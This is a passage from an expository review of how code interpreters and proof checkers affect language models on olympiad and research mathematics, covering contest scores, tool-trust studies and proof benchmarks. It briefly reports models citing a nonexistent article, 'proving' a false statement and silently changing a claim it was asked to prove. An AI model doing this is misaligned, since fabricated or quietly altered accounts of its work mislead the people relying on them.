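| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 26 | 1 |
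| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 16 | 23 | 1 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 120 billion | 12 billion | 3 | 23 | 1 |

With an interpreter and eight attempts each, the larger GPT-OSS model solved 8.3 more problems than the smaller one, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence so far against substitution in the strong sense. The two models had looked nearly identical on AIME, where OpenAI reports that both score at least 96% with tools. The contest problems were hard enough to separate the models and could not have been in any training data.

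The small model scored 35, 28 and 30 in three runs, one of them from another contestant's public notebook with the same settings. Three runs are few, but the gap between the two models is larger than the spread of those runs. The large model's 21 runs ranged from 34 to 42, so its worst run was one problem below the small model's best.

The fall to 26 with 32 attempts is less certain, because it is a single run and one of the runs with three attempts also scored 26. Nitarach attributes the fall to the time limit, since 32 attempts sharing the processor each get less time and are more likely to be wrong or unfinished. In support, the paper estimates that accuracy per attempt fell from 0.61 to 0.52. But a leaderboard reports only a total, and 26 out of 50 is exactly 0.52, so this estimate may be little more than the score in another form. The explanation is still reasonable, and whatever the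 cause, the extra attempts didn't close the gap.

The other results in the table did not follow model size. With Python and three attempts each, GPT-OSS-20B beat Nemotron-Super-120B by 28.3 to 23, though Nemotron has six times as many total parameters and more than three times as many active ones. This is substitution in the strong sense, but the models come from different families and the time limit favours the lighter one. Nitarach concludes that model capability matters more than any prompt adjustment, and capability here is not the same as parameter count.

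Nitarach also tried about 20 other changes to the large model's settings or prompts, and none reliably helped. When prompted to write code first, the model scored 41 on the first run, which looked like an improvement, then 38 and 34, for an average of 37.7. Lin and Xu had likewise found that getting a model to call the interpreter earlier did not make it more accurate.

These are one contestant's leaderboard scores on one set of 50 problems, and every run had the interpreter on. The small model scored lower than the large one when both had Python, but without runs that switched Python off, we can't tell whether it narrowed the gap. The small model also had no training beyond OpenAI's. Nakago reports that Sakana's team found models of about 20 billion parameters easy to improve with existing datasets and those above 100 billion very difficult, so a team that concentrated on the small model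 might have closed some of the 8.3-problem gap.

Štefánik and colleagues mention in a footnote that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, was among the three highest-ranked models in the 2026 contest. If it competed with GPT-OSS-120B under the same time limit, that would be better evidence for the strong sense than anything in Nitarach's table. But they give no score, and the claim is hard to reconcile with how far a 20-billion-parameter model fell behind.

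### What Python added to GPT-OSS-120B

Yoshihara (2026), in *SOTAのさらに先へ*, a talk about Sakana's entry, covers the comparison that Nitarach left out, though only for the large model. GPT-OSS-120B already scored about 98% on AIME 2025, so the team put together a set of 285 contest problems. All have whole-number answers, and many come from 2025 competitions or from sources less likely to appear in English training data. The model attempted each problem 16 times with Python and 16 times without.

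| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | Text only | With Python | At least one of 16 correct, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 64.7% | 72.6% | 92.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65.8% | 73.4% | 90.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.6% | 73.6% | 90.2% |

Python added about 8 points to single-attempt accuracy in every version. It removed 23% of the released model's errors, compared with 86% of o3's on AIME 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from how the team chose its problems, since GPT-OSS-120B had always failed 31 of them at lower reasoning effort. Still, the result fits the idea that an interpreter removes fewer errors when problems depend more on finding an approach.

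Further training helped much less than the interpreter did. The team fine-tuned its model on 22,287 solutions by other strong open models, going through them ten times, for about 10 billion tokens in all. The model's accuracy with Python rose by 0.8 points after an early drop. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell, and reinforcement learning lowered it further. Wu and colleagues had seen the same pattern on OlympiadBench, where training made a model more reliable on a narrower set of problems.

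The reinforcement-learning model was slightly more accurate on a single attempt, and its best public score was 44, against 43 for the fine-tuned model. Sakana submitted the fine-tuned model because the other wrote longer solutions and would have needed a lower temperature to finish in time. Lowering the temperature makes a model favor its most probable tokens, and it somewhat reduced the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy. Every version was short on time. The system first took 342 minutes on 50 practice problems, 42 over the limit. Adding a network that guessed tokens in advance cut this to 253 minutes.

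### Finding the answer and picking it

A contest entry must submit one answer per problem, however many attempts it makes. The organisers found that GPT-OSS-120B solved about 45.5 of the 50 private problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. Nitarach's entry averaged 39.3. The comparison is loose, because Nitarach's scores came from the leaderboard and used eight attempts, but much of the difference must come from choosing the wrong answer from among the attempts.

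Nakago calls these problems easy to guess and hard to verify. The factors of a large number, by contrast, are hard to guess but can be checked with a single multiplication. An interpreter can run checks like that with very little compute. It can't check an answer to an olympiad problem this way unless the model can express the whole problem as a program, and a model that can do that has often solved the problem already.

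Voting works only when the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority of nine attempts is then right 27% of the time, and a majority of 33 only about 12%. More attempts therefore make a correct vote less likely on the problems a model finds hardest. A small model has more such problems than a large one, which may be another reason 32 attempts did not help GPT-OSS-20B.

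Nitarach suggested that a program could check each candidate answer against the conditions in the problem, but did not test this. Yoshihara's team tried having the model compare several complete solutions and choose one, a method Moshkov and colleagues had developed. It seemed able to add up to 8 points, but the results varied too much for the team to rely on it.

The highest scores in such a contest also depend partly on luck. Nitarach's 21 runs of the same program had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. If a thousand teams had each submitted that program once, the best score would probably have been about 45. Nakago points out that with so many entrants, a system with erratic results is more likely to win than one with a slightly better average. The averages in Nitarach's table are therefore better evidence about models than the winning scores are.

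### What an interpreter costs

Tool calls slow training. When Li and colleagues trained ToRL, a step took 118 seconds without tool calls, 237 seconds with one call allowed per attempt, and 288 seconds with two. They capped the number of calls because of this delay, and allowing the second call added only about 2 points of accuracy.

Once a model is in use, most of the cost lies in the tokens it writes. A rough measure of the computation is the number of tokens times the number of active parameters. Hwang and colleagues' THINC-4B averages about 13,500 tokens per attempt, which comes to 13,500 × 4 billion, or 54 trillion. Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose text-only accuracy it matches, has 22 billion active parameters, and

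54 trillion / 22 billion ≈ 2,450

so the large model would have to finish in about 2,500 tokens to be as cheap. That is unlikely on contest problems. Even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote nearly four times as much on such problems. If the large model wrote as much as THINC-4B does, it would need 5.5 times the computation. In the weak sense, then, the small model is a real saving.

The calculation leaves out several things that could move the result either way. It counts only the parameters in use, but the large model has to keep all 235 billion in memory. At one byte each, they would nearly fill three of the H100s from the 2026 contest, while THINC-4B would take up a twentieth of one. A company serving thousands of users can spread the cost of that memory across them, but a single user cannot. The calculation also omits factors that count against THINC-4B, including the time its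 processor spends waiting for code to run, the computation needed to read the output, and the cost of training the model to use Python.

It also assumes that the large model works in text, but the model might write much less with Python. On the generated problems in *MathConstraint*, Python cut GPT-5.5's reasoning tokens by more than three quarters, and a similar reduction would bring Qwen3-235B-A22B close to the break-even point. However, NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter model wrote 41% more with Python on contest problems. An interpreter saves tokens when it replaces a long calculation, but not when it adds checks and experiments to reasoning the model would have written anyway.

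A model with more parameters can need less computation per token. GPT-OSS-120B has more than eight times as many parameters as NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter 2025 winner, but it uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, while the NVIDIA model uses all 14 billion. GPT-OSS-120B therefore needs about a third of the computation per token. Under the contest's limits, its memory use made it close to the largest model an entrant could use.

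By the same measure, and assuming equally long attempts, eight attempts with the large GPT-OSS model take 1.4 times as much computation as eight with the small one. They solve 8.3 more problems, or 1.27 times as many, so the small model uses about 10% less computation per problem solved. This saving is modest for someone who pays by the token and can do without the extra answers, but larger for someone whose hardware has room for only 20 billion parameters.

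## What the code does inside recorded solutions

Researchers use recorded solutions, which keep all of a model's text, code and interpreter output, to see what its programs contributed, because a benchmark score gives only the number of problems solved. The recordings can show whether running code also helps a model find an approach, which it must do for an interpreter to narrow the planning gap between small and large models.

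### How researchers study the recordings

The simplest method is to count tool calls, lines of code or crashes, which software can do without any judgement. The counts are reliable but are weak evidence of whether the code was useful. On one hard AIME 2025 problem, Lin and Xu's ordinary model ran no code in four of 16 attempts and made a median of two calls. Their ASPO version, which was trained to use code earlier, ran code in all 16 and made a median of 13 calls, but it was no more accurate on AIME as a whole.

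To learn what a program contributed, researchers usually have another language model read the solution. *When to Trust Tools?* applied this method to more than 32,000 cases. The grading model received the question, the correct answer, a reference solution and the recorded solution, and replied with one of three codes. The paper includes its prompts but describes no comparison with human graders.

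*From Proof to Program* compares GPT-5's judgments with human ones on a different task, picking out problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers labelled 40 random problems by hand, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's picks. Judging the logic of a long solution is probably harder than judging a problem statement, so small differences in grades for logic don't mean much.

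Researchers can also interfere with a solution while the model is writing it, for example by replacing the interpreter's output with a wrong number. A simple program can then reliably check whether the wrong number appears in the final answer, but the situation is artificial.

### Three uses of code

Lin and Xu read solutions by their trained 8-billion-parameter model and describe three ways it used Python. They give an example of each but don't count how often each occurs.

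In one use, the model turns an insight into a search. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, with a and b different, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The problem asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. The model wrote x for a/(a + b). Seen from the centre, a side of length a spans an angle of 2 arcsin(x/2), and all the angles must add up to a full turn, so

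m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that went through all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, it checked whether the left side minus π changed sign between x = 0 and x = ½, or between ½ and 1. A change of sign means a solution lies in between. The program printed 940, which is correct.

The model did the geometry and used the interpreter for the search, which could miss solutions because the expression could cross zero twice within one interval and have the same sign at both ends. The model didn't consider this and immediately submitted 940. A short argument gives most of the answer without a program. The left side is close to nπ/6 near x = 0 and close to mπ/6 near x = 1, so it must pass through π whenever one of m and n is at most 5 and the other is at least 7. That accounts for 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs, and a little more work rules out the rest.

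In another use, the model explores. It had to find the largest number λ such that, for all positive p, q, r and s, at least one of these equations has a solution a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|:

pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s = 0
qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r = 0

Setting all four numbers to 1 makes the equations identical, and the largest ratio |b|/|a| is then √3, so λ is at most √3. The model wrote short programs to solve the first equation for three other choices of the numbers, and the ratios were about 5.8, infinite and about 4.9. Since none was below √3, it stopped looking for a lower value and tried to prove that √3 always works.

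This last step, which Lin and Xu describe as a rigorous algebraic proof, is wrong. It concludes that every non-real solution of the first equation has a ratio above √3. With p = 1, q = 1.5, r = 2 and s = 2, the first equation is z³ + 3z² + 4z + 2 = 0, and −1 + i solves it with a ratio of 1. The model had assumed that a was positive, although a was −½ in its first example. The answer √3 is still correct, because in such cases the second equation has a solution with a large enough ratio, about 3.9 in this example.

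The remaining use is plain calculation. In a geometry problem, the model worked out the coordinates of a triangle's corners without code and wrote them into a program of more than 100 lines, which constructed another point and printed a perimeter of 192. The coordinates were right, but if one had been wrong, the program would still have run without error and printed a wrong perimeter.

### What changed as ToRL trained

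Li and colleagues found that the share of ToRL's solutions containing code doubled to 80% as the model learned from rewards alone. The share of programs that ran without errors also rose, as did the share of code that the model wrote before its final answer rather than afterwards as a check. The model therefore wrote more working code early enough to affect the answer, but these measurements don't show how often the code did affect it.

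Besides the repaired polynomial program, Li and colleagues give a second example from late in training. Three people share 12 balls numbered 1 to 12 so that their totals are equal, and the model had to name three of the balls that one person holds. It reasoned its way to 2, 10 and 13, then wrote a program to check. The program printed 3, 10 and 12, and the model changed its answer. The first answer was impossible because there is no ball numbered 13, but checking the total would not have exposed the mistake, since both sets add up to 25.

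### Programs that add nothing, or add an error

Checking helped in the ball problem, but often, as in interaction collapse, code only confirms an answer the model has already reached. Hwang and colleagues also describe solutions in which the text spells out an algorithm step by step and the program then repeats it. This wastes tokens but does little other harm.

A more serious failure occurs when the model calculates a wrong value in text and copies it into a program as a constant. The interpreter cannot detect the error, and running the program may make the wrong answer look more trustworthy because it is now a computed result.

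A model can also write the wrong kind of program. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, distinguish calculator-style code, which does the arithmetic within a written solution, from algorithmic code, which expresses the whole problem as a program. One of their problems asks for the first ten-digit prime number in the decimal digits of π. In the failed solution, the model tested 1415926535, found that it was not prime, went back for more digits, and eventually ran out of room for text. A program that moved along the digits in a loop found 5926535897. (Their figure labels the failed solution algorithmic, although by their own definition it is calculator-style.)

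Their other example is less convincing. A program computed 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!) directly and crashed, while a solution that first cancelled 800! by hand succeeded. They blame the choice of style. But the answer has 591 digits, and Python's ordinary division, written `/`, cannot return a number that large. Replacing it with whole-number division, written `//`, would have fixed the program.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on both styles, then trained it to prefer whichever style a teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had chosen for each problem. They report that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0% in the second stage, but those figures are the share of answers that contained code. The share that contained code and were correct rose from 6.6% to 26.7%, or from two problems to eight. This is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the teacher chose the better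 style. The evidence for its choices is that GPT-5 made the same choice in 98 of 100 cases, and two models can easily share a preference.

### Correct output ignored, wrong output believed

A correct program doesn't help if the model ignores its result. *When to Trust Tools?* gives the example of finding the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The squared distance is y² + 2y + 18, which is smallest at y = −1, where it equals 17. The model's program returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its written reasoning and gave that as its answer.

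According to the grading model, the text conflicted with the interpreter's output in 40% to 60% of wrong solutions, and in more than half of these conflicts the final answer followed the text. In every combination of the four models and four benchmarks tested, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from solutions in which the output had been correct. For a model that solves 80% of problems, that is about 3 points of accuracy.

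Some of these errors were easy to prevent. The researchers measured how confident the model was while writing a program by averaging the probabilities of its most likely next tokens. If the average was at least 0.96, software inserted a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, the sentence told it to reconsider the code or the reasoning. This raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 points, and ToRL's from 54.8% to 60.0%, without further training. When the threshold was so low that the models always believed the output, accuracy fell sharply, so their programs must often have been wrong and some distrust was justified.

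Yang, Song and colleagues studied the reverse mistake in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a code executor, and secretly changed every number in its output by 1% to 100%, sometimes reversing the sign as well. If the true result was 1,000, a 50% change could turn it into 1,500 or 667, or the negative of either. On average, the models gave the altered number as their final answer in 35.5% of cases. On problems they could solve without a tool, the rate was still 33.5%. The table gives this second rate for pairs of models from the same family.

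| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 with long reasoning, 30B and 235B | 37.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4, nano and mini | 60.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 55.5% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4, 12B and 31B | 14.9% | 14.9% |

The larger model accepted wrong output less often in three of the five pairs, but the differences between model families were greater than most of the differences between sizes. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model accepted wrong output about a quarter as often as GPT-OSS-120B.

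When the two long-reasoning Qwen models accepted an altered result, their reasoning still mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Six models accepted 40.2% of wrong results that came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the same output came in the user's message. Instructing the models to check conflicting results with further calls lowered acceptance of wrong tool results to 30.4% and did not change accuracy when the tools returned correct results.

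Real interpreters don't multiply their results by 1.5, so it is sensible to trust them on simple arithmetic. The more realistic danger is a program that runs correctly but solves the wrong problem. To catch that, a model has to judge its own program, and both studies suggest that many models do this badly, rejecting correct results and accepting absurd ones.

### Tool-Induced Myopia

*From Proof to Program* tests whether an interpreter makes reasoning worse. The researchers ran seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without an interpreter, on 1,000 competition problems for which Python seemed useful but not sufficient. With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. They then examined only the solutions with correct final answers.

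By most measures, solutions written with the interpreter were slightly worse. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5 preferred the text-only solution 52.4% of the time. Solutions written with the interpreter left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% for text-only solutions. They had fewer arithmetic and algebra errors, but logical errors, unjustified assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly every model, and fewer solutions were free of errors. The researchers call this Tool-Induced Myopia, meaning that a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

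The clearest example is a problem that asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that tried every pairing up to some limit. The program found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this strongly suggests there are no others. There are no others, but the solution doesn't prove it. If the smallest number is n, two of the products add up to at least 2n² + 6n + 2, and the third is at most n² + 9n + 20. These can be equal only if n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, which means n is at most 6. With this bound added, the program's search would have been a complete solution.

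The evidence for a general decline is weaker than this example suggests. The average differences are small, and results varied by model. GPT-5 preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with the interpreter 58.6% of the time and o4-mini's 50.9% of the time. These two models also gained the most accuracy, 12.5 and 19.3 points respectively. The gap between text and tool solutions widened as the number of calls grew, but problems that take 12 calls are probably harder than those that take two, and harder problems lead to more flawed solutions anyway.

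The researchers also read the ten solutions per model that their automatic measures had marked as most suspicious. They found Tool-Induced Myopia in 54.3% of these 70 solutions, so nearly half were false alarms. They looked only for this fault, however, and solutions without it can still contain others.

Two remedies were tested on GPT-4.1. The first told the model to treat code output only as a hint and to derive the solution mathematically. This improved the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% the model scored without an interpreter. At least for this model, some of the interpreter's benefit seems to have come from the shortcuts that the instruction discouraged. The second remedy, training on pairs of good and tool-dependent solutions, raised accuracy to 27.6%, and GPT-5 preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time.

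### A model that works almost entirely in code

Relying on the interpreter does not always do harm. THINC writes nothing but code after a short plan, and it was the most accurate small model in Hwang and colleagues' tests. Its solutions average 349 lines of code, compared with 102 for ASTER, which alternates text and code. The final answer appears in the output of at least one program in 99.2% of THINC's solutions, 88.4% of ReTool's and 74.3% of rStar2-Agent's.

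Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that THINC reasons through code, but the test only checks that the answer appears somewhere in the output. A model that worked out the answer in its plan and then printed it would pass. One recorded solution, to a problem from AIME 2026, shows how a high count can include repetition. The problem asks how many whole numbers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b. The plan notes that a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. The first program tries the possible pairs and prints 70, the correct answer.

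Four more programs rerun the search with a different loop, split the 70 numbers into odd and even, repeat the count using a + 1 and b + 1, and list the 30 missing numbers. All four confirm a result the first program had already found, which is the habit THINC's format is supposed to prevent. None of their output gives the simple explanation for the missing numbers, which are all one less than a prime (26 cases) or one less than the square of a prime (four cases).

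Better evidence comes from solutions whose first programs all crashed. Hwang and colleagues measured how many of these still ended with the right answer. THINC recovered in about two thirds of cases after one crash, in 64% to 69% after two or three in a row, and in 33.3% after five. From one crash to five, ASTER's recovery rate fell from 52.1% to 18.5%, and rStar2-Agent's fell from 39.1% to zero. Probably few solutions started with five crashes, so the later figures are uncertain, and the models crashed on different problems, which makes their rates harder to compare. Still, THINC's rate after one crash is only about 10 points below its overall accuracy, while ASTER's is more than 20 points below. A model can apparently recover using only error messages and further code.

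### Better reasoning or better computing

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for behaviors that distinguish models that reason well with code from weaker ones. The stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. They also used words such as "wait" and "check" more often. Strong and weak models broke problems into smaller parts equally often.

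These habits might be a by-product of ability rather than a cause of it, so the researchers tried to induce them. When a model was about to stop reasoning, they inserted a word such as "wait" to make it continue. This helped with mathematics, ordering and optimisation problems but gave mixed results on spatial, logical and search problems. They also added the habits to training examples, and two of three models improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 6.3% in supervised fine-tuning and 10.7% in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B got worse, which they attribute partly to a drop in its use of words like "wait".

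The useful habits therefore seem to be more about judging results than calculating. Lin and Xu go further and argue that their model learns to think with the interpreter, forming plans that would make no sense without it. The polygon search fits that description, as does the early part of the λ problem. There, three quick experiments steered the model towards the right answer, although the interpreter did not make it better at arguing for that answer.

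Code could also have helped with the λ proof, which made a false claim about every choice of p, q, r and s. A few lines of Python that tried random values would have refuted the claim. The model had used such programs to search for the answer but didn't use one to test its argument. Larger models may be better at knowing when to do this, as they were somewhat better at rejecting altered output. But Payoungkhamdee and colleagues' results suggest that training can teach a 7-billion-parameter model some of this skill.

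## Proofs and research problems, where running code does not settle the answer

Lin and Xu's model found the correct value of λ but gave a faulty proof. A benchmark that compares final answers would count that as a success, as would the AIMO contests, but a mathematician marking the proof would not. Proof tasks are graded on the argument, and an interpreter's output can help a model find that argument but can't replace it.

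### What a search leaves unproved

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, discusses a research question that shows the difference. It concerns networks of points joined by arrows, with at most four arrows touching any point and never two arrows running in opposite directions between the same pair. The problem is to find what share of the points must be deleted, in the worst case, so that no route along the arrows leads back to its start. The answer is 3/7.

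A program can establish half of this. Consider a network of seven points, numbered 0 to 6, with arrows from each point i to i + 1 and i + 3, wrapping around from 6 to 0. The routes i → i + 1 → i + 4 → i form seven triangles, and each point lies on three of them. Deleting two points therefore breaks at most six triangles, so this network needs three deletions. A program could confirm that by trying all 21 pairs. The other half, that no network of any size needs more than 3/7 of its points deleted, requires a proof because no program can try every network.

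Working without tools, the models gave the correct answer, 3/7, in 10.4% of attempts. In the rest they answered 2/5, which is the value for five points all joined to one another. None of the correct answers came with a valid proof that 3/7 is always enough. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited an article that does not exist. With Python, more models would probably have found the seven-point network and scored a point for the answer, but they would still have needed that proof.

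Code is more decisive when a general claim is false, because one counterexample refutes it. MathArena also asks models to prove false statements, to see whether they notice. One such statement, about the puzzle game Lights Out, is false for four points joined in a square, so a program that checked small networks would find this counterexample almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 did not point out the error in three of four attempts. It "proved" the claim once and silently corrected it twice.

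### Olympiad proofs without an interpreter

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Until recently, language models did this poorly. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which also grades proofs. The best scored about 30% and most scored under 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 exam.

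In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, enough for a gold medal, without internet access, tools or code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Three former IMO winners graded its proofs. The result shows that a model can solve these problems without Python, but not how large that model was, because OpenAI did not disclose its design or what each problem cost.

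NVIDIA has disclosed far more about the system it entered in 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system used no formal prover, external tool or internet access. NVIDIA's 2025 AIMO winner, described in an earlier paper also led by Moshkov, ran Python. The 2026 system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion total parameters and 55 billion active ones: the released model, one with further supervised fine-tuning on proofs, and one with further reinforcement learning.

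Proofs complicate the training. ToRL's checker compares a result with a known answer, but a program cannot check a proof that way, so NVIDIA used language models as graders. The fine-tuning set has 414,890 examples, and more than half of them teach the model to judge proofs rather than write them. For reinforcement learning, the team kept 9,597 problems that the released model solved in one to three of four attempts.

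During the contest, the system worked on each problem as follows.

1. The three versions wrote 384 proofs between them, following eight prompts that suggested different strategies, such as proving smaller results first or looking for a counterexample.
2. The two specially trained versions judged each proof eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments called it complete and correct.
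3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best, attached the judges' criticisms, and had the models write 192 revisions. It allowed up to eight rounds in all.
4. All three versions then scored the finalists from 0 to 7, in 48 judgments per proof, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on the other two. The run used about 2.31 billion tokens, or 385 million per problem, roughly 2,000 times as many as NVIDIA's AIMO entry had time to generate for each of its problems.

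Moshkov and colleagues compared three versions of the model and the full system on 30 other problems, worth 210 points in total. Running alone for all eight rounds, the released model scored 162, the fine-tuned version 165 and the reinforcement-learning version 180. All three have the same number of parameters, so the 18-point gain came from training. The full system scored 188 but used more computation than the single versions.

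More attempts by the same model helped much less than attempts by a second, differently trained one. In the first round, 128 attempts by the reinforcement-learning version earned 135 points, and doubling the attempts raised that to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version, which used about as many tokens as the doubling, raised the score from 135 to 159 because that version solved problems the other could not.

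Judging the proofs was the hard part. On a set of 300 proofs, requiring all 16 judgments to accept a proof let through 1.1% of the incorrect ones but also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 let through 17.0% of the incorrect ones. The team chose the strict rule because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, whereas a rejected proof can come back in a later round. Even so, all 16 judges accepted one proof that deserved no points. An explicit counterexample refutes the best value it claimed. In the contest itself, two separate panels of models put the total score at about 32, but on the two hardest problems both gave credit that the official graders withheld.

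An interpreter might have caught the refuted proof, since Python is good at testing a claimed best value. NVIDIA didn't run the system with one, so nobody knows whether it would have scored higher. The team didn't run a smaller model either. Moshkov and colleagues point to NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 as evidence that compact models can come close to the best open ones at writing proofs, but the gold medal went to a very large model that used a very large amount of computation. On final-answer problems, an interpreter often made up for part of the difference in size and computation. On proofs, the Nemotron gains are attributed to training and to varied attempts followed by strict checking.

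### Interpreters and proof checkers

A proof checker offers a different way to judge a proof. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A model can call Lean in the same kind of loop as Python, but the two tools give different guarantees.

A Python loop can check that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n up to a million, but that does not prove the claim for larger numbers. In Lean, a model states the claim for every n and gives an argument, such as that either n or n + 1 must be even. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted, and the claim then holds for every n. An interpreter carries out the computation that a program describes, but a proof checker only verifies an argument, which the model or a person still has to find.

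Lean therefore avoids the compromise that NVIDIA's judges had to make. It never accepts an invalid proof of a formal statement, however many bad attempts a model submits. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question, so for their Lean benchmark Dekoninck and colleagues have someone experienced in Lean compare the two. They also use a separate program to stop models from altering the statement.

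Formal proofs are harder to write than ordinary ones. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91.5% of MathArena's final-answer research questions and proved 35.8% of its Lean statements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% and 47.2%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model tested, scored 64.2% and 17.0%. The two sets contain different questions, so the lower Lean scores can't be attributed to formal proof alone. Every model could use the Lean checker, yet Opus proved nearly three times as many statements as Kimi. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so we can't tell whether model size explains that gap.

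Agents that alternate between writing and checking proofs can settle open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested such agents on 353 open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best agent resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that only alternated between a language model and the proof checker Lean solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. Unlike a successful Python run, a successful Lean check completes the task.

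### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, had ten problems and was open to anyone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the proofs from an internal OpenAI model were probably correct. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and picked the best of several attempts. The company does not say whether the model ran code.

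*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round, which the organisers ran themselves with 30 expert referees. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and check the results. They prompted ChatGPT for a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations. They mention no code interpreter in that prompt or in their descriptions of the four systems, and they ran each system in only one configuration.

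One problem from that round shows how far a model could have gotten with code. Several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

A quick search rules out most large values of p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads. The probability of this is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is too low. The same weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. A Python search could therefore suggest within seconds that the property holds up to 1/3, as well as at 1/2 and 1. Proving this for every choice of weights is much harder, and Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had a proof only for p up to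 10⁻⁴⁶.

ProofCouncil, a harness from a team led at ETH Zurich, proved the property for p = 1/k, for any positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The 2/k result seems to be new, and the referees asked only for minor revisions. The harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, correctly found where the property fails but based the rest of its proof on a false lemma. The referees rejected the proof after constructing a counterexample to the lemma. A program testing small cases might have found one too.

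Referees in this round often found routine steps worked out in great detail and the hardest ones passed over as standard. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that ProofCouncil did best, solving six problems, though First Proof's later figures imply seven. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that the systems lacked one unexpected idea on some unsolved problems, and on others had the right approach but couldn't complete the details.

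In October, five systems tried ten new problems. This time a wrong answer could lose points, so submitting nothing was sometimes better. The scores come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the information about the base models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Main base model | Correct out of 10 |
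|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (five left unanswered) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open model | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that querying GPT-6 Astra once per problem cost $36 in total, while Humanize spent about $2,000 and made major errors in every proof. Spending more than 50 times as much did not make up for a weaker model. Extra spending could help a strong model, as ProofCouncil's nine correct answers for $1,888 show, but MerLean solved fewer problems than one of its own base models did alone. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web. First Proof lists the systems' base models but not whether they could run code, though someone could find out from the harnesses and logs it has published.

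### Code in the research results of autumn 2026

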